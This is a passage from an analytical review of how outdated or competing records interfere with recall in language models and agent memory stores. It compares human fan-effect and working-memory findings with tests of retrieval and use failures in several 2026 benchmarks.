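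The current value is harder to identify in ordinary records, because the newest record may be about something else. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) tested several kinds of memory on 130 questions about facts that had changed. Putting the most recent statements first cut outdated answers to 0.8%, but the model attempted only 72 of the questions, probably because recent statements on other subjects pushed the relevant one out of the prompt. A temporal memory that kept statements both relevant and current reached 98.5% accuracy with no outdated answers. The office assistant likewise needs to identify the September rule as the latest one about customer files, even if a rule about invoices arrived in October.

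### Rival explanations

Chattaraj and Raj attribute the same kind of error to the advantage that causal masking gives early text. They add that attention has to settle on either early or recent values, so one completely overrides the other. They call these explanations post hoc and note that they did not examine attention inside the models to check them.

This account also involves competition for attention, but different values have the advantage. If early text has the advantage, the model should return the January rule most often. Chattaraj and Raj found mostly early values at low loads, but in the overwrite tests for which Guo and colleagues report positions, the very first value was never returned. Measuring attention in an open model on both kinds of stream would test the two accounts directly.

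Chattaraj and Raj base the winner-take-all idea on how accuracy varied between sessions. With 200 or more presentations per key, a session's accuracy for the last values tended to be either above 85% or below 5%. If each of the 46 keys had an independent 50% chance of being answered correctly, most sessions would score between 40% and 60%, and almost none would fall below 5%. So the answers within a session must have been right or wrong together. Attention could cause this, but so could a model that misread the question and reported first values throughout, or a prompt that was cut off before its end.

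Wang and Sun base their idea of a single limited capacity for resisting interference partly on another test, in which they lengthened the values by joining words together. With 20 updates per key, every model's accuracy fell below 40% once values were ten words long. They compare this with people's poorer recall of long words, which they also attribute to limited working memory, the store for information in immediate use. But a model also has more chances to make a mistake in a longer value. A model that copied each word correctly 90% of the time would get a ten-word value right only 35% of the time, even without interference.

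Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, starts by assuming that attention spreads evenly over all *n* values of a key, so the current value gets a share of 1/*n*. This is the formula above with a lead of zero. It predicts 33% accuracy with three values, but the models Chattaraj and Raj tested averaged 94%. Most models must therefore start with a substantial lead for the current value.

Xie's proposed remedy, SleepGate, is inspired by the way sleep may weaken some memories and strengthen others. It works on the keys and contents a model saves for the tokens it has processed. One component flags an entry when a later one seems to concern the same thing. A second gives each entry a retention score between 0 and 1, and a low score sharply reduces the attention the entry can receive. A third can merge related entries, but Xie did not use it in the experiment.

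Xie tested SleepGate in a tiny transformer with 793,000 parameters, trained on artificial sequences about one item at a time.

| Values given to the item | Accuracy with SleepGate | Outdated answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 97.0% | 3.5% |
| 15 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 20 | 30.5% | 55.5% |
| 30 | 16.5% | 62.0% |

None of the five alternatives scored above 18%, but this comparison provides little evidence about interference. The ordinary transformer scored only 8% even when the item had a single value and no others to confuse it with, so it had not learned the basic task.

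The collapse at 30 values probably happened because SleepGate failed to give some outdated entries a low retention score. This fits Xie's suggestion that SleepGate could not tell so many similar entries apart better than Xie's other suggestion, that small amounts of attention to 29 outdated entries add up. A retention score of 0.01 lowers an entry's attention score by about 23, so 29 such entries would together receive only about three billionths of the current entry's attention if their scores were otherwise equal.

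### Whether people can let go of old associations

Retrieval can be described as competition in both people and models. In Mensink and Raaijmakers' account of human recall, a memory's chance of being recalled depends on its strength relative to that of its competitors. The softmax share has the same form, with e raised to the score as the strength. Cue overload describes the same competition without a formula. Guo and colleagues call the resemblance a computational analogy and claim no shared biological mechanism. Many kinds of competition can be written as a ratio of strengths, so the match is weak evidence of a common cause.

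Wang and Sun suggest that people also reduce the competition by detaching outdated associations before storing new ones, and that language models cannot do this. They cite *Updating of working memory* (Oberauer and Vockenberg, 2009), in which participants remembered letters or patterns in separate positions and replaced them up to 20 times. But participants made an update faster when a replaced item returned to its old position than when it appeared in a different one, so some of the old link must have remained.

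In *Removing information from working memory with a delay* (Dames, Li and colleagues, 2024), 219 people memorised six words in six boxes and then received cues to forget some of them. They still recognised the words they were cued to forget as well as the others, but were much worse at saying which box each had been in. Forgetting these words did not improve memory for the words already stored.

How people try to forget also matters. *Changes to information in working memory depend on distinct removal operations* found that proactive interference persisted when people replaced a thought or cleared their minds, but disappeared when they suppressed the thought. People can therefore weaken an old association, though not always or completely.

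Older material may also stop competing on its own. According to *When Does Episodic Memory Contribute to Performance in Tests of Working Memory?*, interference in short memory tests comes mostly from the last three or four trials. If at most four outdated values could compete, the share in the formula would level off at 83% for a lead of 3. This would resemble the plateau Wang and Sun describe in people, although successive trials are not quite the same as successive versions of one fact.

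A transformer cannot loosen an old association in the same way. It computes the June rule's keys before it reaches the September rule, and later text does not change them, so the model can only give the June rule less weight. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, found a small group of attention heads in Gemma and Llama models that does something similar. These heads pass on an updated association and use it when the model is asked about that item. The earlier record remains intact, however, and the model can use it again if later text raises its score.

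## How to test for a fan effect, and what competes with what

In an update test, each new value replaces the one before it, so only the latest is correct. The fan effect concerns competition between facts that are all true. For example, a client of the office assistant's company may have three contacts, each responsible for a different contract.

### A small fan test

The table shows an eight-fact version of Anderson's 1974 experiment. The lawyer and the pilot each have a fan of three because each appears in three facts. The baker, the nurse and all the places each have a fan of one.

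| Person | Studied places | False pair in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | park, bank, church | lawyer–school |
| Pilot | school, museum, harbour | pilot–park |
| Baker | tower | baker–garden |
| Nurse | garden | nurse–tower |

The model reads a list of eight sentences such as "The lawyer is in the park". It then judges whether each of twelve test sentences was on the list. Four of the twelve are foils, which, like Anderson's, recombine people and places from the list.

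Accepting a studied pair is a hit, and accepting a foil is a false alarm. Suppose the model accepts all eight studied pairs and one foil, lawyer–school. Its hit rate is 100% at both fans, but its false-alarm rate is 50% at a fan of three and zero at a fan of one. Its overall accuracy of 11 out of 12 would not show this difference.

The list also has to stay the same length as fan rises. In their first fan experiment, Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 lists of 32 pairs. One list used 32 people and 32 places once each, and another used 16 people and 16 places twice each. Accuracy was 99.1% at a fan of one and 91.5% at a fan of two.

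### What ACT-R predicts

ACT-R, the model of human thought that includes Anderson's account of the fan effect, gives each stored fact an activation *A*. Facts with lower activation take longer to retrieve and produce more errors.

*A* = *B* + Σ *W*ⱼ × (*S* − ln fanⱼ)

*B* depends on how the fact was used in the past. The sum covers the cues in the question, here the person and the place. *W*ⱼ is the weight of cue *j*, and the weights add up to a fixed total. *S* is the strength of a link from a cue that leads to only one fact.

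The logarithm comes from a probability. *The Connection Between Associative Memory and Semantic Similarity* (Link, Frassinelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that the strength of a link reflects how much a cue raises the chance that a fact is the one needed. If "lawyer" leads to three equally likely facts, each has a one-in-three chance of being needed, and ln(1/3) is −ln 3.

With a total weight of 1, the person and the place get 0.5 each. Lawyer–park should then have 0.5 × ln 3, or 0.55, less activation than baker–tower. If the park also had a fan of three, the difference would be 1.10. Each doubling of fan lowers activation by the same amount, so going from one fact to two lowers it as much as going from ten to twenty.

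### Uncertainty before errors

Roberts, Moore and colleagues ran the first fan test on language models in *Large Language Model Recall Uncertainty is Modulated by the Fan Effect* (2024). Their prompt listed people and places in Anderson's 26-fact pattern and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "According to the list, in the Park, the Doctor is". They recorded the probabilities of "present" and "absent" as the next word. They took the median across 50 slightly altered copies of each model so that the results would not depend on the peculiarities of one set of weights.

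They ran this test on two models, Mistral and SOLAR. When a pair was not on the list, both models gave "absent" a lower probability as the person's fan rose. The place's fan had a weaker effect in Mistral and the opposite effect in SOLAR. For pairs that were on the list, fan made no significant difference.

Some experiments with people also found a fan effect when one object was in several places but not when several people were in one place. One explanation is that the effect disappears when related facts fit into a single mental model. For example, a single scene can hold three people in a park, but not one lawyer in three places. *Differential fan effect and attentional focus*, by Sohn, Anderson and colleagues, describes this explanation as a rival to competition between associations. The language models' results are weak evidence for a similar process. The two models are not independent,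 because SOLAR's developers built it from Mistral, and their results for places still differed.

Roberts and colleagues also tested whether fan could come from training data. They listed half the members of a category, such as birds, and asked the models about the other half. They used human ratings of how typical each bird is as a stand-in for fan, because a typical bird shares features with many others. Mistral and SOLAR were less confident that an unlisted bird was absent from the list if it was typical, but four other models, including Llama-3, showed no significant effect.

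Roberts and colleagues compare the task to looking for a card in a deck. Someone who finds the card is certain it is there, but someone who doesn't find it may have overlooked it, which is easier to do with a common card than a strange one. The analysis covered only the models' correct answers, so it measured hesitation. The researchers note that the effect may be too weak to cause mistakes.

### More false alarms, but no fewer hits

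GPT-4.1 made mistakes when Cao and colleagues extended their test to a fan of 20. They replaced people and places with made-up codes for objects and locations, so that the model could not rely on associations from its training. Each list had 980 pairs, with seven levels of fan mixed in random order. The test added 980 false pairs per list, so five lists gave 9,800 questions.

For each question, the researchers also calculated the model's evidence that the pair was "old", meaning on the list, and not "new":

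evidence = ln(P(old) / P(new))

A score of zero means even odds, and a positive score counts as accepting the pair.

| Measure | Fan of 1 | Fan of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Studied pairs accepted (hits) | 97.0% | 98.8% |
| False pairs accepted (false alarms) | 16.9% | 52.5% |
| Mean evidence for studied pairs | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Mean evidence for false pairs | −4.7 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 still recognised the studied pairs, but it accepted more false ones. False alarms hardly changed between fans of one and two, and began to rise at three.

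More false alarms could mean that the model was readier to say "yes" to everything. Psychologists separate this readiness from the ability to tell the two kinds of pair apart with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from 50%, measured in standard deviations of a normal curve. The rates in the table give a d′ of about 2.8 at a fan of one and 2.2 at a fan of 20, so the model became worse at telling true pairs from false ones. But Cao and colleagues found that d′ did not fall at every step in between, so part of the rise in false alarms probably came from the model becoming readier to say "yes".

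The figure for a fan of 20 needs some caution. Twenty objects and twenty locations can form only 400 pairs, and the list contained 400 studied pairs at that level, which would leave none to use as false pairs. Some of the studied or false pairs counted there must therefore have included an item with a different fan. This problem does not arise at a fan of three, where the rise began.

The build-up of earlier questions in the prompt had a larger effect than fan, raising false alarms from 12.7% to 64.9% over the test. Questions about all levels of fan came in random order, so prompt length cannot by itself explain the fan effect. However, an object with a fan of 20 came up in about 40 questions, compared with about two for an object with a fan of one. The questions may therefore have made the high-fan codes even more familiar than the list had already made them.

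People also accept more false pairs as fan rises, but the effect on hits varies between experiments. Cao and colleagues cite a 1983 experiment in which false alarms rose from 9% at a fan of one to 22% at a fan of four, with no consistent change in hits. In a 1977 experiment, going from a fan of one to two raised false alarms from 3% to 7% and lowered hits from 98% to 90%. GPT-4.1's results are closer to those of the 1983 experiment than the 1977 one.

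### Why a false pair can look familiar

On the simplest reading of ACT-R, a studied pair should lose activation as fan rises. If the fans of its object and location both rise from 1 to 20, the loss should be ln 20, or about 3.0. GPT-4.1's evidence score for studied pairs instead rose by 1.7. This result counts against the simplest reading but not every version of ACT-R, because the evidence score isn't activation, and a fuller model would also have to describe how someone rejects a false pair.

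Cao and colleagues favour an explanation based on familiarity. In global matching, a person compares a test pair with everything they have studied and adds up the matches. For the small list above, a studied fact might add five points if it shares both words with the test pair and one point if it shares only one.

| Test pair | Person's fan | Calculation | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker–tower (studied) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
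| Lawyer–park (studied) | 3 | 5 + 1 + 1 | 7 |
| Baker–garden (false) | 1 | 1 + 1 | 2 |
| Lawyer–school (false) | 3 | 3 + 1 | 4 |

Someone who accepts every pair with more than three points will correctly reject baker–garden but wrongly accept lawyer–school. They will still correctly accept the studied pairs, because the familiarity of those pairs rises too.

This explains why false alarms can rise without hits falling. But in this simple version both kinds of pair gain two points, whereas GPT-4.1's evidence rose by 4.7 for false pairs and 1.7 for studied ones, so simple addition cannot be the whole explanation. Cao and colleagues plan to fit both theories to the individual answers, and they acknowledge that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They studied only GPT-4.1's behaviour, so they could not check whether anything inside the model adds up matches this way.

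### Competition among neighbouring vectors

In a memory store, records compete before the language model reads any of them. With dense retrieval, records that are similar in meaning can compete even if they share no name or word.

*The Interference Gap* ran fan tests on people and on dense retrieval systems. One system, DPR, put the right sentence first in 94.1% of searches at a fan of one, 58.2% at four and 44.7% at eight. The 112 people were 91.2% accurate at a fan of one and 71.8% at four.

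However, people judged whole sentences, whereas the search was given only a person's name. If four sentences are about the same person, the name alone doesn't identify the right one, and a search that picks at random among them will succeed 25% of the time. Some of DPR's decline therefore comes from the task itself. Its 58.2% is well above 25%, which suggests that the target sentences were easier to find than their competitors for some other reason. These figures are weak evidence that dense retrieval is more prone to interference than people are.

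Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, studied how competition affects records of different ages. They stored 1,000 facts with dates spread over 30 simulated days and searched for them on the last day. The search multiplied each record's similarity to the query by a factor that shrank with the record's age *t*:

score = similarity × (1 + β*t*)^(−0.5)

They then fitted a forgetting curve in which accuracy after *t* days is proportional to *t*^(−*b*). A larger *b* means steeper forgetting, and *b* is about 0.5 for people. With no competing records, *b* was about 0.009, so a fact would keep 97% of its day-one accuracy at 30 days. With 10,000 competitors, *b* was 0.460, and the fact would keep only 21%.

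The age factor does little harm when nothing competes, because a record with a low score can still rank first. But a newer record can outrank a better match. If β is 0.2, for example, a perfect match with a similarity of 1 scores 0.38 after 30 days, below the 0.46 of a one-day-old record with a similarity of 0.5.

Barman and colleagues conclude that crowding causes forgetting and that time does not, but the steep curve comes from crowding combined with the age factor they built into the search. *Generative Agents* similarly builds in a preference for recent records. Their comparison shows that the age factor has little effect without competitors. Competitors alone, however, would not make older records harder to find than newer ones, because the search would not otherwise take age into account.

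### Searching by words instead

The same team's second paper, *The Price of Meaning* (Barman, Starenky and colleagues, 2026), compared five kinds of memory. It measured a *b* of 0.440 for an embedding store and 0.478 for a store that linked similar records in a graph. When the facts were in the prompt of Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell abruptly, from almost perfect with fewer than 100 competing facts to close to zero with 200.

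BM25, which searches by shared words, had a *b* of zero. Barman and colleagues argue that it avoided forgetting by giving up search by meaning, and their evidence is that it agreed with the embedding search on only 15.5% of queries. Agreement is an indirect measure of usefulness, because two searches can return different records that are both helpful, and a record that only the word search finds may be the right one.

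BM25's zero is also less impressive than it appears, because the methods describe an age factor for the two embedding-based stores but not for BM25. Its results therefore had no obvious reason to vary with age. A word search can face competition too, for example among the four rules that all contain the words "customer files". Barman and colleagues discuss combining the two kinds of search but did not test the combination.

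They also present a proof that forgetting is inevitable in stores that search by meaning. Any record has a neighbourhood of similar meanings, and each new record has some chance, *p*, of landing in it. After *n* new records, the chance that the neighbourhood is still empty is about

e^(−*pn*)

If *p* is one in a thousand, this chance is 37% after 1,000 records and less than 1% after 5,000. It approaches zero as the store grows, however small *p* is. The proof shows that a store that never deletes anything will eventually contain competitors. It does not show how often they will outrank the right record, and it doesn't cover systems that check results against an exact list. The office assistant could use such a list to look up the current rule by name.

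### Whether a matching curve shows a shared cause

Barman and colleagues, who declare a financial interest in the company Dynamis Labs, say in their first paper that the resemblance to people is "not an analogy". They argue that brains and embedding stores both fail because they organise information by meaning and retrieve it by closeness. Their main evidence is a *b* of 0.460, close to the human value.

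The researchers' choices partly shaped that number. They tried many combinations of noise and age factor and acknowledge that the reported value comes from a tuned region of these settings. They also chose the form of the age factor to match research on human forgetting. In the second paper, they adjusted β until the embedding store reproduced the result of the first. Even with the settings fixed, *b* ranged from 0.342 to 0.823 across five runs of the first experiment.

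The explanation also fits poorly with the team's own results. According to the first paper, embedding models are prone to interference because almost all the variation in their long lists of numbers lies in about 16 directions. Both BGE-large and a smaller model, MiniLM, had that count. Yet BGE-large had a *b* below 0.004 with up to 50,000 competitors when the researchers used all 1,024 of its numbers, while MiniLM failed completely with 20 similar competitors for each fact. The count alone therefore cannot explain the failures.

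A test for false memories has fewer adjustable settings. People who study words such as "bed", "rest" and "tired" often remember "sleep", although it was not on the list. Barman and colleagues used embeddings to compare 24 such missing words with their lists, and counted a word as remembered if its similarity passed a threshold set just high enough to reject all unrelated words. With BGE-large, 58.3% of the missing words passed, close to the human rate of about 55%.

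That figure is 14 of the 24 words, so one more or one fewer would change it by four percentage points. In the second paper, MiniLM accepted only 20.8%. Qwen2.5-7B, with the list in its prompt, accepted none, and GPT-4.1 accepted 11.4% in a similar test by Cao and colleagues. If closeness of meaning were enough to produce the human rate, these systems should differ less. Retention after widely spaced practice also differed from that of people, with the embedding store retaining 99.4% of facts and people about 65%.

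Link and colleagues tested the connection better by using embeddings to predict a new result in people. Dutch speakers learned sentences in which no person or place appeared twice. The researchers created the fan with groups of related words, such as "admiral" and "colonel", which they chose with the help of embeddings. When a group had four members instead of two, average response times rose from 1.85 seconds to between 1.90 and 1.92 seconds, and accuracy fell from 93% to 92%.

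The effect is small, and a statistical comparison gave it only moderate support. But the researchers used the embeddings to choose the words before anyone took the test, so they could not tune the selection to fit the answers. Link and colleagues also show that the link strength in ACT-R and the similarity of words in one family of embedding models approximate the same quantity, a measure of how much more often two things occur together than by chance. People and embeddings may therefore both reflect the statistics of language, though possibly through very different mechanisms.

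### True details in a false combination

For an agent, the error that Cao and colleagues measured means combining real details in a way that was never true. Suppose an agent's memory store contains records that customer files go to the legal team and tax invoices go to the outside auditor. Asked whether tax invoices go to the legal team, the agent may say "yes" because it has seen both tax invoices and the legal team mentioned many times. Unlike an outdated rule, which was once correct, this answer never had any record to support it. The same error could attach one client's details to another client.

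Cao and colleagues' results suggest that the agent will approve a false combination more often than it rejects a true one. In a permission check, approving a false combination lets a forbidden action through, while rejecting a true one only blocks an allowed action. The study used lists of hundreds of meaningless codes, which were much harder than most company records, so its error rates should not carry over to those records.

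A model can also make this kind of error when every item has a fan of one. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) tested 16 open models on lists that paired eight nouns with eight action words. After some random text, they named one noun and asked for its action. The strongest model, Qwen2.5-14B, was right 97.9% of the time, but most of the others made many errors.

The researchers trained linear probes to read the right pairing from the hidden states. Among the 14 models with enough errors to analyse, the probes recovered the right action for about 32% of the models' wrong answers on average, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the eight actions. When the researchers changed only the noun in the question, the probes gave the action paired with the new noun about half of the time on average. Probes that detected only which words were present would have done so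 12.5% of the time.

Ravulapalli and colleagues then pushed the hidden state towards the action the probe had read, without supplying the right answer. This raised accuracy in all eight models they tried, by an average of 16.8 percentage points. A push of the same size in a random direction corrected fewer errors. So when a model gave a wrong combination, it sometimes still had the right one in usable form. The method requires access to the model's internal calculations, and it also made some correct answers wrong because the probe was sometimes mistaken.

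*Slot Machines* found a related weakness in open and commercial models, which often misread sentences that required them to attach information about two things to the same word.

A company that cannot look inside its model can still check the agent's answers against the memory store. The check has to find one current record that contains both "tax invoices" and "legal team" and links them in the way the agent's answer does. If it confirms only that both terms appear somewhere in the records, it will pass the false rule.

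## How to find where interference enters an agent's memory

Most of the tests described so far examine the search or the model separately. To find out which one made the office assistant send a file to the wrong team, an investigator has to run them together and record what the search passed to the model.

### Adding one kind of competitor at a time

The investigator starts with a question, its correct answer and a store that contains the right record. They then add records of a single kind, such as repeats of an old rule, and leave everything else alone. Any change in the answers must come from the added records. For each question, the investigator notes whether the right record reached the prompt and whether the answer was correct. Across many questions,

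P(correct) = P(fetched) × P(correct given fetched)

If P(fetched) drops, the added records have pushed the right one out of the search results. If P(correct given fetched) drops, the model has the right record but follows it less often. The formula assumes that the agent cannot answer correctly without the record. That assumption is reasonable for a company's own rules, but not for facts the model may have learned in training.

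Ding and colleagues call this approach Controlled Memory Interference. They applied it to 50 travel-planning scenarios in which a traveller had made a lasting change to a preference, such as a budget or a type of food. To each scenario they added two, four or eight records of one of four kinds. For the office assistant, the four kinds would be:

- neutral records, which resemble the rules in wording and length but do not affect where customer files go
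- unrelated records, about something else entirely
- repeated history, which restates an old rule
- direct conflict, which names a different recipient for customer files

The search returned three records for each question, and the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered. With no added records, the agent adopted the traveller's new preference in 84% of scenarios. The table shows the results with eight added records.

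| Added records | Lexical: fetched | Lexical: correct if fetched | Lexical: correct | Dense: fetched | Dense: correct if fetched | Dense: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Unrelated | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Repeated history | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Direct conflict | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.40 |

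The kind of record mattered much more than the number. With lexical search, eight unrelated records lowered the score by 2 points, while eight conflicting ones lowered it by 50. With dense search, unrelated records lowered the score by 18 points. In a separate test, Ding and colleagues added filler to grow the store from 3 records to 135, and adoption of new preferences fell only from 51% to 45.5%, though not steadily.

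The two results for direct conflict look similar until they are split. With lexical search, the right record reached the prompt in 17 of the 50 scenarios, and the model answered all 17 correctly:

17/50 × 17/17 = 0.34 × 1.00 = 0.34

With dense search, it reached the prompt in 27 scenarios, and the model answered 20 of them correctly:

27/50 × 20/27 = 0.54 × 0.74 = 0.40

All 33 failures with lexical retrieval therefore happened during the search. Of the 30 failures with dense retrieval, 23 happened during the search and 7 happened after the right record had reached the prompt.

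The agent's resistance to updates did not make it better at keeping settled preferences. Ding and colleagues tested this by giving the traveller a one-off exception and then asking for the usual preference. Adding repeated history left accuracy unchanged at 92%, while direct conflict lowered it to 54% with dense search.

The same pattern appeared with three other embedding models, although the size of the loss varied. The difference between lexical and dense search was less consistent. In four other datasets, Ding and colleagues let outdated versions of a fact accumulate until the store held 135 records. Adoption of updates fell by 72 to 94 points with lexical search but by 4 to 12 with dense search. The travel scenarios, where both methods did badly, are therefore a poor guide to which method is safer for a particular store.

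### Finer divisions of the failure

P(correct given fetched) covers a different set of scenarios each time the search results change, so it describes where failures occur but does not measure the effect of competitors on the model. Without competitors, the model failed in 8 of the 50 scenarios. Those 8 may be among the 33 that the search missed, so the perfect score of 17 out of 17 does not mean that conflict made the model more reliable.

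An investigator can avoid this problem by putting the right record into every prompt by hand. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) used this method to diagnose why agents failed to use stored facts about a user, for example when they recommended a picnic in an open field to someone with a pollen allergy. The researchers first inserted the original conversation that mentioned the allergy. If the answer improved, the search was at fault. If it did not, they inserted a plain statement of the allergy. If the answer then improved, the model had failed to pick the fact out of the conversation. Otherwise, it had the fact but did not apply it.

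The search also cannot fetch what the agent never stored. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats keeping a record, fetching it, using it and benefiting from it as separate conditions. Adding the storage step to the formula gives

P(correct) = P(stored) × P(fetched given stored) × P(correct given fetched)

If the office assistant had shortened the September announcement to "new rule for customer files", the search could return that record every time and the agent would still have no information about the legal team. Someone who tested only whether the search returned the September record would wrongly blame the model.

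### Recent records and official-sounding ones

Competing records can also differ in how they present a value. Ding and colleagues tested this by adding an invalid record to a store of 24 and measuring how often the agent adopted it. Some invalid records were merely recent, while others presented the false value as a lasting change or an official correction.

| Presentation of the invalid record | Adopted, lexical search | Adopted, dense search |
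|---|---|---|
| Ordinary background | 2% | 0% |
| Recent mention | 2% | 0% |
| Lasting update | 23% | 12% |
| Official correction | 26% | 14% |

Each figure comes from 100 cases, so the small differences between the last two rows could be due to chance. The increase from a recent mention to a lasting update is much larger. In these scenarios, a false record had almost no influence when it was simply new, but a good deal when it was described as a rule change.

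Recency mattered more in the four other datasets. When an invalid record was merely recent, the agent adopted it in 36% to 47% of cases with lexical search and 6% to 21% with dense search. Presenting the record as the latest update raised these figures to between 49% and 93%. Three invalid records that repeated the same value were sometimes more effective than one presented as an update, with adoption as high as 92%.

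Genuine updates are also worded as updates, so an agent that ignored such wording would miss real changes. To tell genuine updates from false ones, the agent needs information from outside the text, such as who wrote the record. These tests counted wrong preferences and did not involve harmful actions.

### One outdated record is enough

Eight competing records are a lot for a search that returns only three. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of a single competitor. They gave models four numbered statements for each of 74 questions and explained that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower one. One set of prompts contained the current statement and three unrelated ones. The other set contained the current statement, an outdated one and two unrelated ones, so the prompts were the same length.

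Both models answered every question correctly when the prompt left out the outdated statement. Adding it lowered accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 new errors across the two models, the model answered with the outdated value. Every prompt contained the correct statement, so P(fetched) was 1 and the whole loss occurred in the use stage.

Training may have contributed to these errors, because the outdated statements were often true and the updates false. In one example, the official language of Japan changes from Japanese to Swedish. Training alone did not cause the errors, since both models answered "Swedish" when the outdated statement was absent. But an outdated statement that agrees with what a model learned in training may interfere more than an old company rule would. Reversing which statement came first, or using invented countries, would show how much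 this matters.

*StaleBench* took real changes, such as footballers moving between teams, from the public database Wikidata. Its questions named the player but not the team, so every version matched about equally well. The outdated version came first in 53.0% of dense searches and 59.2% of lexical ones. Most of the 468 facts tested had two versions, so similarity search did about as well as choosing at random.

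*StaleBench* then compared two systems that ranked the same current record first for every question. One had deleted the older versions, and the other left them lower in the results. Without dates in the prompt, Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of questions correctly with the first system and 32.7% with the second. For GLM-4.6, the figures were 97.9% and 68.4%. The systems' results differed only below the top record, so a measure based only on that record would rate them as equal.

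However, these prompts gave the model little basis for choosing between contradictory statements, because they included no dates and did not explain the order. When *StaleBench* showed the year of each statement, Qwen's score with the older versions present rose from 32.7% to 98.3%, so much of the loss came from missing information. The failures that Poikarayil and colleagues found are harder to explain this way, because their prompts indicated which statement was newer.

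### Changes that nobody announces

In all these tests, the new record gives a new value for the same thing, but people often report changes less directly. A user who has told an assistant that they cycle to work may later say they broke a leg without mentioning the commute. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 such scenarios, each with three questions. The first is whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes it does, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. The third requests help that depends on the change, such as a commuting plan for the week.

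Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the models tested, at 55.2% overall. The table shows its scores for changes that affect the same fact, such as a new lease in another city, and those that affect a different fact, such as the broken leg.

| Question | Same fact | Different fact |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the old fact still holds | 92% | 69% |
| Takes the old fact for granted | 30% | 14% |
| Depends on the change without mentioning it | 71% | 55% |

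Gemini received the whole history in its prompt, so its errors did not come from a search. When asked whether a fact was out of date, the model usually recognised that it was, but it went along with a user who assumed the fact was still true. For the office assistant, asking "Which team gets customer files now?" is probably safer than saying "Send this to the auditor, as usual".

Chao and colleagues also ran the memory system LightMem with the older model GPT-4o-mini. It fetched the new information for 77.5% of the direct questions and the same share of those that took the old fact for granted. When it had the new information, it failed on 56.1% of the direct questions and 99.0% of the others. Changing only the wording of the question therefore lowered P(correct given fetched) from about 0.44 to 0.01 and left P(fetched) unchanged.

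LightMem could have corrected the problem earlier, when the new information arrived. It recalled the related old record in 60.5% of cases, but classified only 3.3% of those records as needing an update. The old and new versions then stayed in the store with no link between them.

### Which stage fails more often

*MINTEVAL* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer histories, including edits to Wikipedia articles and changes to software. The histories averaged 86 updates each, and seven systems answered an average of 27.9% of the questions correctly. For four of these systems, the researchers checked whether the necessary evidence from the Wikipedia histories reached the answering model. The evidence reached the model in 58.3% of cases, but in 25.2% of all cases the model had the evidence and still answered wrongly, so about 33% of the answers were correct.

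Lee and colleagues conclude that fetching and building memories is the main bottleneck because it accounts for a loss of 41.7 points. But the evidence reached the model on only the remaining 58.3% of questions, and the model failed on 43% of those (25.2 / 58.3), so the two stages were about equally unreliable. At these rates, accuracy would rise to about 57% if the evidence always reached the model, or to about 58% if the model always correctly used the evidence it already receives.

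Questions about the latest state were easier (average score 47.5%) than questions about an earlier one (21.0%). Chattaraj and Raj found the opposite when they put whole streams of updates into a single prompt. Both results can be true, because a question about "two edits ago" also requires counting backwards, and some memory systems discard or rewrite old versions before anyone asks about them.

Whether errors arise mostly in retrieving memories or in using them depends heavily on the material. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) used questions about ordinary long conversations. Retrieval failed to supply the evidence for 11% to 46% of questions, depending on the system, while the model failed to use the evidence it received for only 4% to 8%. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes tasks in which a memory conflicts with other evidence or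 only some memories are still valid. In three memory systems, 61% to 62% of the errors on this benchmark came after the search had returned the relevant memory. Models probably have little trouble using a retrieved memory when no other information competes with it.

Better search also changes which failures remain. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) found that in stronger memory systems, the agent fetched evidence but didn't use it in a larger share of failures, although failing to fetch the evidence was still the most common problem. Testing an agent with weak search may therefore miss problems in the use stage that appear once the search improves.

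### Mixing search methods

Lexical and dense search often miss different records, so combining them can raise P(fetched). Ding and colleagues gave each record a combined score:

score = α × lexical score + (1 − α) × dense score

A small program chose α for each question from signals such as how closely the two methods agreed. The researchers trained one version of it on ordinary cases and another on a mixture that included conflicting records. On new travel scenarios with conflicting records, the second version fetched the right record 98.6% of the time, compared with 52.9% for the first. Correct answers rose from 38.6% to 68.6%. Across the five datasets, the gains in correct answers ranged from 11 to 61 points.

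Nearly all of the gain in the travel scenarios came from fetching the right record more often. The search fetched it in 52.9% of cases before the change and 98.6% after, while correct answers rose from 38.6% to 68.6%. If every correct answer depended on the right record, the agent answered correctly in 73% of the cases where that record was fetched before the change (0.386 / 0.529) and 70% after (0.686 / 0.986). The search still returned outdated records alongside the right one, and it ranked the right one above them in only 25.7% of cases. A program trained with one embedding model did slightly worse than a fixed mixture when the researchers switched to another embedding model, until they retrained the program.

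The benefit of combining lexical and dense search depends on which method the combination replaces. Yuan and colleagues combined the two to search raw pieces of conversation, then had an LLM rerank the results. Failures in the search stage fell to 11.4%, compared with 35.3% for lexical search alone and 15.8% for dense search alone.

### Removing replaced records

An outdated record that is no longer in the store cannot take a place in the results or compete with the current record in the prompt. The next table shows how Qwen2.5-14B performed on *StaleBench* with four ways of handling versions.

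| Treatment of old and new versions | Current version ranked first | Correct answers, no dates shown | Correct answers, dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all and rank by similarity | 46.4% | 55.8% | 95.9% |
| Keep all and put the newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 32.9% | 95.7% |
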